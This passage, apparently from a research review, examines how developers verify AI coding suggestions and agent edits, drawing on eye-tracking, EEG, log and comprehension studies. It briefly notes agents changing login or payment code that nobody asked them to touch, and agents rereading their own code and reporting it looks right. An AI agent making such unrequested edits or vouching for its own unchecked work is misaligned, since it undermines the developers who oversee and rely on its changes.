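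The labels also help explain the overall acceptance rate of 34.0%. Participants accepted 80% of the suggestions they were verifying, but only 7% of those that appeared while they were writing new code. The overall rate therefore mixes considered decisions with suggestions that people typed past.

### Checking after acceptance

Participants used the deferring label 61 times and accepted the suggestion in about 98% of these cases. These make up about 60 of roughly 350 acceptances, or one in six. The label accounts for only 1.4% of session time because it covers the moment when participants postpone checking, not the check that follows.

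Mozannar and colleagues give two reasons why programmers postpone checking a suggestion. Some want to see the code in its normal colours first, and sometimes a line makes no sense until more code has been written. In one of their examples, Copilot writes a class line by line and suggests a call to a method named `cost` before it suggests the method itself. The programmer then has little choice but to accept the call provisionally or reject it.

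After 53.2% of the deferrals, participants verified the suggestion immediately. They also returned to 19% of the accepted suggestions that they had already verified on screen. Including these later checks makes a large difference to the average verification time:

| Before accepting, the participant | Time until acceptance | Time including later checks | Share before acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
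| Deferred the check | 3.25 s | 15.21 s | 21% |
| Verified the suggestion | 3.96 s | 7.03 s | 56% |

A log that stops at acceptance would miss almost four fifths of the time participants spent checking deferred suggestions. It would also show that they accepted these suggestions slightly faster than others, which could look like carelessness.

Developers probably reread less often, but for longer, than these averages suggest. If the averages cover all accepted suggestions in each group, the extra 12 seconds for deferred suggestions come from about half of them, at about 22 seconds each. The extra 3 seconds for the others come from one in five, at about 16 seconds each, which is still enough time to read several lines closely.

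Participants may still have checked the remaining 46.8% of deferred suggestions later, because the figure covers only what they did next. Someone may have accepted three more lines and then read all four together, or run the program. Others may have forgotten to check, and the published averages don't show how often that happened.

Participants edited 53% of the deferred suggestions, compared with 18% of those they verified before accepting. They may have found more faults in the deferred ones, or they may have accepted them as rough drafts they already intended to change. In either case, pressing Tab didn't mean they approved of the code. Deferred suggestions averaged 76 characters and the others 69, so length doesn't seem to explain why participants deferred, although a comparison with 61 cases could miss a moderate difference.

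Mozannar and colleagues recommend counting the accepted suggestions that survive for a certain time, such as ten minutes. Like other retention measures, this would exclude suggestions that developers reread and deleted, but not the ones they never checked.

### Checks with and without a plan

How developers check a suggestion seems to depend on whether they know what the code should look like. In *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) observed 20 programmers (15 from academia and 5 from industry) who used Copilot for 20 to 40 minutes while talking through what they were doing. The researchers distinguish acceleration, in which the programmer knows what to write and uses Copilot to get there faster, from exploration, in which the programmer is unsure how to proceed and uses Copilot to find an approach.

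During acceleration, participants mostly checked suggestions by what the researchers call pattern matching. They looked for an expected function name or control structure and rejected the suggestion if it wasn't there. One participant turned down a loop because they wanted a recursive solution, and another dismissed a 16-line suggestion after four seconds. Quick checks could still catch errors. One participant accepted a call to `handshake()`, checked whether that function existed, and changed the name to `do_dh_handshake()`, apparently without losing their train of thought.

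Participants who were exploring checked more deliberately, in four ways:

- They examined the code, sometimes line by line.
- They ran the whole program, or tried a single function on a small input such as `"helloworld"`.
- They relied on static analysis, which looks for errors without running the program. One participant never ran their Rust code because the editor was constantly checking it.
- They looked up functions in the documentation.

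Copilot could show up to ten alternative suggestions in a side panel, and some participants also compared these. One participant trusted a call to an unfamiliar library because several of the suggestions contained it. This is a weak check because the suggestions all come from the same model and can share the same mistake.

Running code made up a larger share of checking time in acceleration than in exploration, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that code is often too incomplete to run during exploration, and that careful examination takes up so much time that it reduces the share spent running code. Developers who know what they want may also prefer to decide quickly and find any mistakes by running the program. That would fit the Clover study, where students who ran their programs more often decided faster.

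The number of runs also depends on the task. Participants spent the most time running code in a task that produced a plot, even though another task came with a ready-made test case. Barke and colleagues suspect that plots are more fun to look at. A high number of runs may therefore mean that the output was interesting or easy to judge, not that the developer was particularly careful.

### Repairing faulty code or throwing it away

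In *Expectation vs. Experience*, Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman (2022) had 24 participants, nearly all students, solve one Python task with Copilot and another with a conventional completion tool that suggests single tokens, with 20 minutes for each. Tang and colleagues gave participants in their repair study code selected for its faults, whereas these participants had to discover for themselves that something was wrong.

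Twelve participants tried to repair Copilot's mistakes, though five of them would do so only if the code was easy to read. Seven others said they would discard faulty code and write their own without trying to repair it. One participant deleted a whole function because they didn't understand it well enough to debug it.

People also delete code that is fine. In Barke and colleagues' study, a participant accepted a 15-line suggestion and immediately deleted the contents of its branches because they wanted only the outer structure. A retention measure would probably count this suggestion as a failure, even though it gave the participant what they wanted.

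Participants failed to finish 5 of the 24 tasks with Copilot and 2 of the 24 without it, a difference that isn't statistically significant. Three of the five failures began with incorrect code from Copilot. The participants recognised the errors but underestimated how long they would take to fix. One of them had accepted a regular expression, a compact pattern for matching text, to extract links from a web page. They were still trying to fix it when time ran out, although a different method would have been much easier. The same participant was relaxed about leaving checks until later, remarking about generated code, "Not exactly sure what this does. I'll figure it out later."

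Running a program can also show that it fails without showing why. One participant in *Grounded Copilot* accepted code that opened a file for reading only, and the program failed when it tried to write to the file. The participant couldn't explain the failure, spent a long time on an unrelated fix, and never completed the task.

### Which checks find a missing case

Suppose that a developer wants a function that returns the longest word in a list, or an empty string if the list is empty. The tool suggests this:

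```python
def longest(words):
    best = words[0]
    for word in words:
        if len(word) > len(best):
            best = word
    return best
```

The developer tries `longest(["fig", "banana", "kiwi"])` and gets `banana`, which is correct. But an empty list has no first element, so `longest([])` stops with an error at `words[0]`.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Does it find this fault? |
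|---|---|---|---|
| Skimming | Unexpected names or structure | Errors in code that has the expected shape | Probably not, because the loop looks right |
| Close reading | Errors for inputs that nobody has tried, and their causes | Cases the reader doesn't think of | Yes, if the reader asks what `words[0]` does with an empty list |
| Running the sample | A crash or wrong result for that input | Errors for any other input | No |
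| Running `longest([])` | A crash or wrong result for an empty list | Errors for any other input | Yes, immediately |
| Editing | Problems in the lines the developer works on | Problems elsewhere | Perhaps, if the edit involves `words[0]` |
| Rewriting | Differences from the developer's own solution | Mistakes that both versions share | Only if the developer thinks of the empty list |

Replacing `words[0]` with `""` fixes the function, but rewriting it may not. An experienced Python developer might replace the whole body with `return max(words, key=len)`, which is shorter but also fails on an empty list. The documentation would help here because it explains what `max` does when there is nothing to compare. A type checker would normally accept both versions because an empty list of words is still a list of words.

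Every successful check requires the developer to think of the empty list, or to use a test written by someone who did. Whether they then read or run the code matters less. The inputs of a test run are therefore more informative than the number of runs, but many editor logs record only that the program ran.

### Whether the older time shares still hold

Mozannar and colleagues studied Copilot as it was in August 2022, when it offered only inline suggestions. *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness* (Shihab, Hundhausen and colleagues, 2025) studied a 2024 version that also had a chat panel. Ten students each added two similar features to an unfamiliar web application of 3,818 lines, the first without Copilot and the second with it. They had up to 30 minutes per feature and could run a test suite at any time. Three analysts labelled the screen recordings.

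| Activity | Without Copilot | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 30.5% | 19.8% |
| Viewing code | 26.6% | 22.0% |
| Viewing Copilot's responses | 0% | 12.5% |
| Writing prompts | 0% | 14.3% |
| Running tests and viewing the results | 3.8% | 8.3% |
| Viewing the application | 10.8% | 10.0% |
| Viewing the browser's developer tools | 6.8% | 2.6% |
| Viewing other web pages | 13.5% | 1.9% |

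Shihab and colleagues see a shift from implementation to verification. The share of time students spent on tests more than doubled with Copilot, but with ten students this could be chance (p = 0.164). Tests, the application and the developer tools all show how the program behaves, and together they took up 21.4% of the students' time without Copilot and 20.9% with it. The students may have used the test suite more and the browser less, without spending a larger share of their time checking the program's behaviour. They were also more familiar with the application and its tests by the time they used Copilot.

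If students did check more with Copilot, they did it by reading. Viewing code and viewing Copilot's responses add up to 34.4%, compared with 26.6% for viewing code without Copilot. But chat responses contain explanations as well as code, and some of this reading replaced web searches. Once generated code was in the file, rereading it counted as viewing code, as did reading the rest of the application, so these labels can't show how often students deferred a check. The analysts also relied partly on the cursor's position to judge what a student was paying attention to.

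Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Interact with AI?*, come closest to repeating the earlier study. They adapted its labelling tool and gave 76 participants, mostly recruited from university courses, up to 25 minutes to work on a Python or Java task. Sixty-two could use any AI assistant, and most chose ChatGPT. The other 14 worked without AI. The share of labelled intervals that involved running code was about 10 percentage points higher in the AI group, and the share that involved reading and comprehension was about 15 points lower.

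This suggests that people with AI assistants rely more on running code and less on reading, but the comparison has weaknesses. The 14 participants without AI had rarely or never used it for programming, so the groups may have differed from the start. "Reading" included any text, not just generated code. Wu and colleagues also encouraged participants to divide their sessions into about 20 intervals, which makes each interval more than a minute long on average. A two-second check can be labeled separately in a five-second video segment, but it will usually go unrecorded in an interval longer than a minute.

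The extra runs didn't guarantee correct programs. In the AI group, 32 of the 62 participants completed every part of their task, but only 10 of them got every part right. The researchers chose tasks with clear outputs so that participants could easily see whether their code worked. Some may have noticed errors and run out of time to fix them, but others probably mistook a program that ran for a correct one.

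The 22.4% figure for verifying suggestions is best treated as historical. It comes from short tasks with an early completion tool that half of the participants were using for the first time, and newer studies use different categories and tools. Developers probably still do much of their checking after acceptance, since they have just as much reason as before to read code in context. They may check even more after acceptance with chat assistants, because they have to fit code from a separate panel into the program.

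Outside the laboratory, running the code also seems to be the most common check. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 527 written accounts in which researchers described a recent task done with AI. Of these accounts, 52.8% mentioned running the code, 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% mentioned review by another person. The true share who ran the code is probably higher, because researchers who wrote only about inspecting a plot weren't counted as having run the code that drew it.

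Running code is a less useful check when nobody knows the right answer in advance, which is common in research. If a simulation produces a plausible curve, the researcher may have no independent result to compare it with. Respondents' confidence in their own evaluation wasn't reliably related to the checks they reported. It was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in their ability to do the task alone.

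Developers who work with coding agents also report relatively little use of automated tests. In a survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 63% compared an agent's output with the requirements and 56% inspected diffs, but only 38% relied on automated tests. *Programming by Chat* (Tang and Xu, 2026) found in 11,579 chat sessions that some developers leave part of the checking to the AI system. If the assistant runs the tests, a log can contain many test runs even though the developer never looked at the results.

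## How gaze measures relate to comprehension

A developer can run code successfully without understanding it, so researchers often look for signs of understanding in fixations instead. *EyeLayer* (2026), a paper on using human gaze to improve automatic code summaries, states a strong version of the eye-mind hypothesis, in which the length of a fixation directly reflects the time the reader needs to process the code being looked at. But in studies that measured both gaze and performance, longer fixations did not reliably indicate better understanding.

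### What a long fixation can mean

Suppose three developers read the loop `for (int i = n; i > 0; i /= 2)`, and each looks at `i /= 2` for 600 milliseconds.

- Dana finds the line difficult. She rarely sees loops that halve a number, so she needs a moment to work out what this one does.
- Emil is being careful. He understood the line immediately and is checking that the loop will end.
- Farah is confused. She doesn't know what `/=` means, and she moves on without finding out.

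Dana and Emil could say that the loop runs four times when `n` is 8, while Farah could only guess, but the eye tracker recorded the same fixation for all three.

Researchers interpret longer fixations differently. Su and colleagues see them as a possible sign of deeper processing, while Elfares, Çalıklı and Khamis (2025), in *GazeCopilot*, see them as a sign of difficulty. Their tool tracks a developer's gaze during reading and includes any signs of struggle in a prompt asking Copilot to improve the code. One such sign is an average fixation longer than 241 milliseconds. This threshold was the average for novices reading well-structured code in an earlier study, so roughly half of such readers would probably exceed it even when the code is fine.

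Short saccades are ambiguous too. Khojah and colleagues treated them as a sign of line-by-line reading but acknowledge that difficult content can also shorten them.

Some experiments support the link between gaze measures and difficulty. *Refactoring for Novices in Java* (2026), a study of 32 beginners, found that moving part of a program into a separate method could disrupt comprehension and increase visual effort, even though the new method had a potentially helpful name. Elfares and colleagues found that fixation length, fixation count and pupil size all differed between messy code and Copilot's improved version, and the messy code appeared more demanding. However, their 25 participants always read the messy version first, so they already knew something about the program when they read the improved one.

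The tool's success is also weak evidence that it interprets gaze correctly. Participants answered two questions about each program before and after the rewrite. Their scores rose by 1.44 points out of 2 with the gaze-based prompt and by 0.56 with prompts they wrote themselves. But a fixed prompt, which described every reader as struggling in every way, raised scores by 1.32. Most of the advantage over the participants' own prompts therefore didn't depend on measuring gaze.

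### Different gaze, similar quiz scores

Su and colleagues changed how people read a program by changing only how it appeared on screen. Their 53 participants, recruited mainly on campus, each read three short Java programs. One program appeared all at once, one character by character, and one in syntactic units. In the syntactic display, a loop started as an empty frame, `for () {}`, then the starting value, condition, update and body appeared in that order. The researchers varied which program appeared in which display.

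The gaze analysis excluded nine people, eight because of incomplete recordings and one because of too few usable fixations. The remaining 44 made fewer but longer fixations with the two moving displays than with the static one. They also read more linearly with the moving displays, with shorter jumps and fewer returns to earlier code. Of the two moving displays, the syntactic one produced fewer and longer fixations, but reading was about equally linear in both.

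After each program, participants took a retention quiz without seeing the code, then a comprehension quiz with the code available. Each quiz had seven questions.

| Display | Retention score | Comprehension score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole program at once | 4.66 | 4.89 |
| Character by character | 4.43 | 4.93 |
| By syntactic unit | 4.36 | 5.00 |

The static display had the highest retention score and the lowest comprehension score, but the differences are small. The largest, 0.30 points, amounts to 13 points across all 44 participants. The paper doesn't report how much individual scores varied or a significance test for the quizzes, so even this difference could easily be due to chance. Several participants said the moving displays helped them remember the code, but the retention scores don't support this.

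Su and colleagues suggest that the quizzes were too easy to reveal differences, with scores near the maximum. But if each question was worth one point, a score of 5.00 is only 71%. A more likely problem with the comprehension quiz is that participants could reread the code while answering, which would hide much of what they had missed the first time.

The gaze differences may also be smaller than they look. The paper reports values of Cohen's d, a standard measure of effect size, of around 5 for static against moving displays, which would mean the two groups hardly overlap. But according to the appendix, each value is a coefficient divided by its standard error, which measures how certain a difference is, not how large. If the model for fixation length used the logarithmic scale described in the appendix, fixations were only about 3% to 9% longer with the moving displays.

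The longer fixations could also mean that readers were waiting for new code, which is a simpler explanation than deeper processing. This fourth possible meaning has nothing to do with how well someone understands the code. A new token appeared every 200 to 340 milliseconds, about as long as a typical fixation, so a reader who had finished with one token often had to wait for the next and could do so without moving their eyes. Early on, there was also little else to look at.

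Su and colleagues compared averages between displays, so their results don't show whether people with longer fixations understood more than others who saw the same display. Their published data would allow a direct test of this.

### What 34 seconds of slow text can't show

The programs in this experiment computed prime numbers or a factorial, or defined a vehicle that can accelerate. Each fitted on one screen, and participants could look at it for at most 34 seconds without scrolling, editing or running anything. They were preparing for a quiz, not deciding whether to use the code. Someone who reviews a long change has to choose which parts to read, and this experiment doesn't show which display would help with that.

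The static program was visible for the full 34-second limit, although seven participants stopped early. The moving displays took up to 30 seconds to finish and then stayed on screen for another four. If the code appeared at a steady pace, an average token was visible for about 19 seconds. Participants got similar scores with the moving displays even though they had much less time to look at most of the code. This could mean these displays make reading more efficient, or that 19 seconds was enough for such simple programs.

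Su and colleagues also displayed text 20 to 34 times more slowly than GPT-5 models produce it, citing a speed of about 99 tokens per second for those models. At that speed, a program that took 30 seconds to appear in the laboratory would appear in about 1 to 1.5 seconds, which leaves time for only a few fixations.

In interviews, 60% of participants said they usually wait for the output to finish before reading it. One said it is better to let ChatGPT finish because it can produce 50 lines in less than a second. For these people, the static display is probably closest to everyday use. Others switch tabs or take a break while they wait.

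Any study that measures looking time on a chat assistant's answer may count time that someone spent watching the code appear without trying to read it. Researchers can reduce this problem by reporting looking time separately for the periods before and after the output is complete.

### Brain activity and blinking with an AI assistant

In *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (Burelli, Calefato and colleagues, 2026), 60 computer science students at two universities, in Bari and Copenhagen, each worked on two Java tasks for up to 20 minutes. They had ChatGPT in a side panel for one task and no AI for the other, in random order. The researchers recorded brain activity and gaze at both sites, and skin response and heart rate only in Bari.

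Burelli and colleagues measured brain activity with electrodes on the scalp and calculated the ratio of theta waves (4 to 8 cycles per second) to alpha waves (8 to 12). Theta activity tends to rise and alpha activity to fall when a task demands more mental effort. In the first task, students with ChatGPT had a lower ratio than students without it. In the second task, the ratio hardly differed, but students with ChatGPT blinked more. People tend to blink less when they read something demanding on a screen, so the researchers interpret both results as signs of lower cognitive engagement when students used ChatGPT.

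Each of these comparisons is between different people, because nobody did the same task twice. The published coefficients also make it possible to follow each group from one task to the next. The table shows the estimated differences from students who did the first task without AI:

| Group and task | Theta/alpha ratio | Blink rate |
|---|---|---|
| Started without AI: first task, no AI | 0 | 0 |
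| Started without AI: second task, with AI | −0.87 | +0.91 |
| Started with AI: first task, with AI | −1.11 | +0.04 |
| Started with AI: second task, no AI | −1.03 | −0.81 |

The theta/alpha ratio was clearly higher in only one of the four situations, the first task without AI. Students who started with ChatGPT had almost the same ratio after they lost access to it. Perhaps working without AI required more effort, but growing familiarity with the experiment offset this. Or perhaps only the start of the experiment was demanding, and ChatGPT made it easier. About 82% of the students used AI tools daily, so starting without one may have been unusual or stressful for them. Averaged over both tasks, the difference between working with and without AI is about −0.5, less than half of the difference in the first task.

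The result for blinking is more consistent than the paper suggests. Both groups blinked more with ChatGPT than without it, by 0.91 and 0.85. This points to a real difference between working with and without ChatGPT, but not necessarily to lower engagement with the code. Students with ChatGPT could pause while it wrote an answer, and they had to shift their gaze between the chat and the editor, which can also trigger blinks. The software counted any loss of the eye signal lasting 200 to 400 milliseconds as a blink, so it could count a quick glance at the keyboard and miss very short blinks.

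Lower engagement also doesn't necessarily mean worse checking. A student who lets ChatGPT write routine code may have more attention left for the logic. The recordings cover reading the diagrams that described the task, writing prompts, typing and waiting, so an average over them can't show how much effort students put into checking the generated code.

Burelli and colleagues found no difference in the number or length of fixations between students working with and without AI in either task. They had expected shorter fixations with AI, which would follow if students worked less hard with it and if long fixations are a sign of effort. Fixation length also didn't reliably predict how well students did. In the middle of the task, students who blinked more tended to write worse programs with AI but better ones without it. The better programs would be hard to explain if blinking simply meant disengagement.

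All these differences are small compared with the differences between people. Access to AI explained about 7% of the variation in blink rate in the second task. AI access and task order together explained about 2% of the variation in the theta/alpha ratio. An individual developer's blink rate or brain activity is therefore a poor guide to how engaged they are.

### When the AI writes the answer

An assistant can write a good program for someone who doesn't understand it, so program quality isn't the same as comprehension. The same problem arises when researchers ask people to explain code. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Mohamed, Parvin and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of novice programmers as they summarised code with and without AI. The paper appeared in the education track of the International Conference on Software Engineering.

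With AI, the novices changed which parts of the code they looked at and how many times they looked at them. They also engaged with method calls, loops and arguments (the values passed to a method) at a different depth. Their summaries were longer, but neither human nor automatic ratings of them were significantly higher. Less experienced students tended to ask the AI directly for a summary rather than ask it to clarify the code or evaluate a summary.

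A student who asks for a summary and copies it can get a good rating without reading the code. The similar ratings therefore don't show that students understood the code equally well with and without AI. To find out, researchers would have to take the AI away and ask the students what the code does.

Less reading doesn't always mean less understanding. In *Programmer Visual Attention During Context-Aware Code Summarization* (2024), ten Java programmers each summarised 40 methods from five large projects, without using AI to generate the summaries. As they worked through the methods, they read fewer words and reread them less often, probably because they had learned how each project was organised and needed to look up less.

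### Evidence that can separate the explanations

The order in which people look at code may indicate comprehension better than the length of their fixations. *Identifying Effective Program Comprehension Strategies through Gaze Transitions over Syntactic Elements* (Horikawa, Uwano and Yoshioka, 2026) reanalysed recordings of students answering questions about short Java programs, such as what value a variable has at a given point. In 119 of the 200 usable task recordings, the student answered correctly in time. Students were about as likely to look at the update part of a loop, such as `i++`, whether or not they did so. But those who answered correctly more often moved their gaze from the update to the condition, as one might when working through the loop step by step.

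This could be a sign of understanding, but the programs also differed in difficulty. Of the 119 successful tasks, 84 came from the easy half of the programs, and 69 of the 81 failures came from the difficult half. Some of the differences in gaze may therefore come from the programs' structure. The significance tests don't rule this out. Horikawa and colleagues report chi-squared values in the thousands, but a comparison of 200 independent tasks can't produce a value above 200, so they must have counted many observations from each task separately.

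A better test would compare people reading the same line, and would collect other evidence about what they understood:

| Evidence | Difficulty | Care | Confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a question about the line | Usually right, but slow | Usually right and quick | Often wrong or a guess |
| Fixation on a simpler version of the line | Shorter | Still long if the line is important | Shorter |
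| Next places the reader looks | Code that explains the line | Code that could make the line fail | No clear pattern, or the reader moves on |
| Planted error in the line | Found once the reader understands the line | Usually found | Usually missed |

These are expectations rather than established results, and one reader can fit several columns. Farah might start out confused, look up `/=`, and then check the loop as carefully as Emil. If researchers ask about the line only at the end of the session, they can't tell whether she understood it during the long fixation or ten minutes later.

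An experiment could vary difficulty and care separately. Researchers could write easy and hard versions of functions that do the same thing, and tell half of the participants that they will have to explain the code afterwards. If difficulty lengthens fixations, they should be longer on the hard version in both groups. If care lengthens fixations, they should be longer in the group that expects to explain the code, even on the easy version. Researchers could then ask participants about individual lines, without letting them see the code or use an AI assistant, to learn which long fixations ended in understanding.

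## Laboratory studies of reviewing a coding agent's edits

When a coding agent edits several files at once, the developer has to judge a set of changes, some in places nobody asked the agent to touch. In *Rasoi*, Sahni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a developer who wants customers to get a confirmation email after submitting a catering request. The agent should need to change only the request form and the notification code. If it also changes the login or payment code, the email may still arrive, and each file may look reasonable in the diff.

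One prototype draws a map of the program after each edit and marks the parts that the agent added, modified or removed. Twelve developers used it on their own projects for a week, and it helped them notice changes they hadn't requested. The projects had no planted errors, so it is hard to tell how many of these changes the developers would have missed in an ordinary diff.

Developers can respond to an agent's edits in several ways, and many switch between them within a session:

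| What the developer does | What a log or recording captures | What the developer may not have read |
|---|---|---|
| Watches the agent work | The agent's panel is visible while it runs | Anything that scrolls past |
| Reads the agent's summary | The summary is on screen | The code |
| Opens the diff | Changed lines are on screen | Lines further down, and unchanged code that the edit affects |
| Accepts file by file | One click per file | The contents of any file |
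| Accepts everything | One click | Any of the changes |
| Sends the next prompt | A new prompt, with the earlier edits still in place | Any of the changes |

Developers also seem to become less involved when the agent does the editing. Appelt and Glauben (2026), in *From Assistants to Agents*, had 24 developers work on unfamiliar programs with either Copilot's question-and-answer mode or its agent mode. The agent cut average completion time by 61.7%, but the code was not significantly more correct. Appelt and Glauben describe developers shifting from active collaboration to passive supervision.

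### Comprehension after working with an agent

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested how well people understand a program an agent has written for them. They asked 54 computer science students to build "zic-zac-zoe", a web game on a 5×5 board in which each player places two symbols per turn and wins by filling a row or column. The students had up to 50 minutes and worked in three files, for the page's structure, its style and the game's logic.

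The researchers randomly assigned each student one of two assistants, both based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. One was an agent that edited the student's files, showed the edits as diffs and summarised them in at most two sentences. The other was a chatbot that couldn't see the student's code and gave only short, generic snippets, so students had to write or adapt the code themselves. None of the students knew that a test would follow.

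The students who used the agent finished sooner and met more of the 15 rules used to score the game. *(Im)Paired Programming: The Productivity-Understanding Gap* (2026), a blog post about the study, reports a 35-percentage-point difference in accuracy, which would be about five rules. The figure is second-hand, and the post wrongly describes the chatbot as a copilot.

The students then answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets that the questions included.

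| Question | Agent | Chatbot | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these names and elements are in your code? | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
| What is this snippet for? | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| What would happen if this snippet changed? | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

The four rows average about 67% for the agent group and 84% for the chatbot group. Balepur and colleagues report an overall effect size above 0.80, which is large by convention. If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.80 means the average chatbot user did better than about 79% of the agent users.

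The largest difference by far is in recognising one's own code. The agent users did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. However, both snippets did the same thing, though one might go through the board by row and column and the other through a single list of squares. A student could have read the agent's version carefully, understood it and later forgotten which of the two it was.

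The question about purpose is a better test of understanding, and the agent users did clearly worse on it. But the two groups did equally well at predicting the effect of a change, which is close to what a reviewer has to do. The researchers suggest that these prediction questions may have been too easy, or that students who work with an agent still learn how the website behaves. Both groups scored about 75%, however, which left room for a difference to appear. None of the questions asked students to find an error, so the scores don't show how many faults each group would have caught.

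The experiment also compares reviewing code with writing it, rather than careful review with careless review. People who write a function themselves usually have to think about each line, and the chatbot users spent longer on the task, so it is not surprising that they remembered more.

In a second task, all the students had 20 minutes to extend their game with only the chatbot's help, for instance by adding a reset button. The two groups did about equally well. In the researchers' statistical model, starting from better code raised the agent users' score by about 18 percentage points, while their lower comprehension reduced it by about 20. The researchers didn't assign comprehension at random, so these estimates are less certain than the comparison between the two assistants.

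### Accepting file by file or all at once

The interface recorded how each agent user dealt with the proposed edits. Sending another prompt without deciding accepted them automatically.

| How the student handled edits | Students who did this | Share of interactions | Average comprehension | Average background score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent another prompt (auto-accept) | 6 | 5% | 62% | 60% |
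| Edited by hand or rejected | 15 | 32% | 66% | 68% |
| Clicked "Accept All" | 20 | 49% | 66% | 67% |
| Accepted each file | 7 | 14% | 78% | 71% |

Students who accepted edits file by file understood more than those who auto-accepted, but scored below the chatbot group's average of about 84%. The rows overlap because the 27 agent users often handled different edits in different ways, so a student who accepted one edit file by file and ten with "Accept All" counts fully in both rows.

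The students also chose how to review, and the more careful reviewers tended to know more beforehand. The background score comes from a web programming quiz the students took before the task. In the researchers' regression, each extra point on this quiz goes with about half a point more on comprehension. The 11-point difference in background between the first and last rows would therefore account for nearly 6 of the 16 points between their comprehension scores.

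Reviewing file by file could explain the remaining 10 points, but so could motivation or interest. Understanding the code may also lead students to review this way, because those who already know how the three files fit together can check each one quickly, and those who are lost gain little from opening them.

Balepur and colleagues conclude that current ways of reviewing may never replace writing code for comprehension, but their regression makes this less certain. For a student with a typical background score of 67%, the published coefficients predict a comprehension score of about 82% if the student accepted every edit file by file, and 66% if the student always clicked "Accept All". The file-by-file prediction is almost the same as the chatbot average. However, only seven students ever accepted edits file by file, and the coefficients come without margins of error, so the data don't firmly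 support either the paper's conclusion or the idea that file-by-file review can match the chatbot for comprehension.

As with inline suggestions, accepting an edit doesn't show that the student read it. The researchers group rejecting an edit with editing by hand, although students can reject an edit without reading it and usually have to do some reading to edit by hand.

The students' comments suggest that many read little of the code. Two said they felt no need to review changes because they could see the website working in the preview. Another rarely reviewed changes, despite expecting this to be "detrimental in the long run". Students in both groups had a fair idea of how well they understood their code. Their ratings of their own understanding explained about a third of the variation in comprehension scores.

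To test whether the way developers accept edits has an effect of its own, researchers would have to assign it, for example by removing the "Accept All" button for half of the participants. They would also need larger changes, because a developer clicking through 40 files may stop reading after the first few.

### What experienced developers did while the agent worked

*Beyond the Prompt* by Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), which shares its title with the eye-tracking study of novices by Mohamed and colleagues, followed ten experienced professional developers through the whole process. They used GitHub Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.6 for up to two hours and 15 minutes in March 2026. They worked on a web application for golf competitions, with about 67,000 lines of code that none of them had seen before.

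The developers had to build a form for creating tournaments, divided into six tasks with 136 automated tests in total. They could run the tests at any time but couldn't see the test code, and they had to pass every test for one task before starting the next. After each task, the researchers asked them how they had proceeded and how their solution worked. Three language models graded the answers by comparing the explanation of the solution with the code the developer had submitted. The maximum score for the first two tasks was 14 points.

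The researchers assigned every moment of the screen recordings to one of 14 activity states, adapting the scheme that Shihab and colleagues used with students. The new scheme has separate states for watching the agent work, reading its response, inspecting its changes before accepting or rejecting them, testing on the command line, looking at the running application, and reading source code.

Qiao and colleagues then divided the developers at the median for tests passed and again at the median for explanations:

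| Group | Tests passed | Explanation score | Time watching the agent | Time reading source code | Prompts asking the agent to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many tests, better explanations (4 people) | 104.5 | 10.8 | 24.7% | 1.5% | 17% |
| Many tests, weaker explanations (P06) | 112 | 0 | 11.7% | Rarely | 29.5% |
| Few tests, better explanations (P08) | 31 | 10 | 38.0% | 0.7% | 6.5% |
| Few tests, weaker explanations (4 people) | 43.5 | 8.5 | 11.3% | 7.7% | 20.0% |

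The 17% in the first row can be calculated from the other published averages. On average, the ten developers spent about 19% of their time watching the agent and about 4% reading source code, not counting code in the agent's responses and diffs. In a full-length session, that is roughly 26 minutes of watching and five minutes of reading.

The four developers in the last row spent the most time inspecting the agent's changes before accepting them, while P06 rarely did so. P08 spent the largest share of time testing on the command line. The share of time spent on their own checking differed by at most 4.8 percentage points between the five developers with better explanations and the other five, or about six and a half minutes of a full session.

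The share of time spent watching the agent differed much more, at 27% for the better explainers and 11% for the others. One developer, P10, watched for 39.6% of the session, but without P10 the better explainers' figure would still be about 24%. Following the agent's work may have helped these developers understand it. They may also have watched more because they gave the agent longer jobs and had to wait. Qiao and colleagues suggest using eye tracking to find out where developers actually look.

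### Two developers whose results diverged

P06 passed 112 tests, the number in the first four tasks, but received no points for explaining the first two. "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files," P06 said. The interviews began after the first task, so P06 had good reason to expect more questions about the code but still didn't read it.

P08 passed only 31 tests. The first task had three tests and the second had 35, so P08 must have got stuck on the second after passing 28 of its tests. P08 still scored 10 points for explaining the two tasks, just enough to count as a high score.

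P06 could work this way partly because the researchers had supplied thorough tests. P06's code reached the inspection depth "tested" but not "understood". Outside a laboratory, someone has to write such tests. If an agent writes both the program and the tests, both can contain the same misunderstanding, and a developer who hasn't looked at the files is unlikely to notice.

### Asking the agent to check its own work

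The two groups that most often asked the agent to check its work, P06 and the four developers in the last row of the table, also spent the least time testing on the command line. Developers who delegate checking may do less of it themselves, which would be worrying if the agent fails to detect its own mistakes.

The evidence for this is thin, because most of the contrast comes from P06 and P08. The two groups of four made such requests in 17% and 20% of their prompts. Developers wrote an average of 38 prompts each, so the difference is about one request per person. One developer just above the median passed 67 tests and one just below it passed 65, so a couple of tests could have changed the groups.

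Although they tested less, the four developers in the last row spent more time inspecting the agent's changes than any other group. They also read the most source code, but one person did most of that reading. They may have read more because their programs weren't working. In this sample, developers who read more of the code didn't explain it better.

Asking an agent to check its work can be sensible. *How Developers Use AI Agents* (2025) describes how agents can share testing and review with developers, and a test suite written by somebody else gives the same result whether the agent or a developer runs it. The check is weaker when the agent only rereads its own code and reports that it looks right. Qiao and colleagues recorded whether a request for a check gave a specific reason, such as a visible error, but the overall percentages combine requests with and without one.

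### Screen recordings from METR's trial

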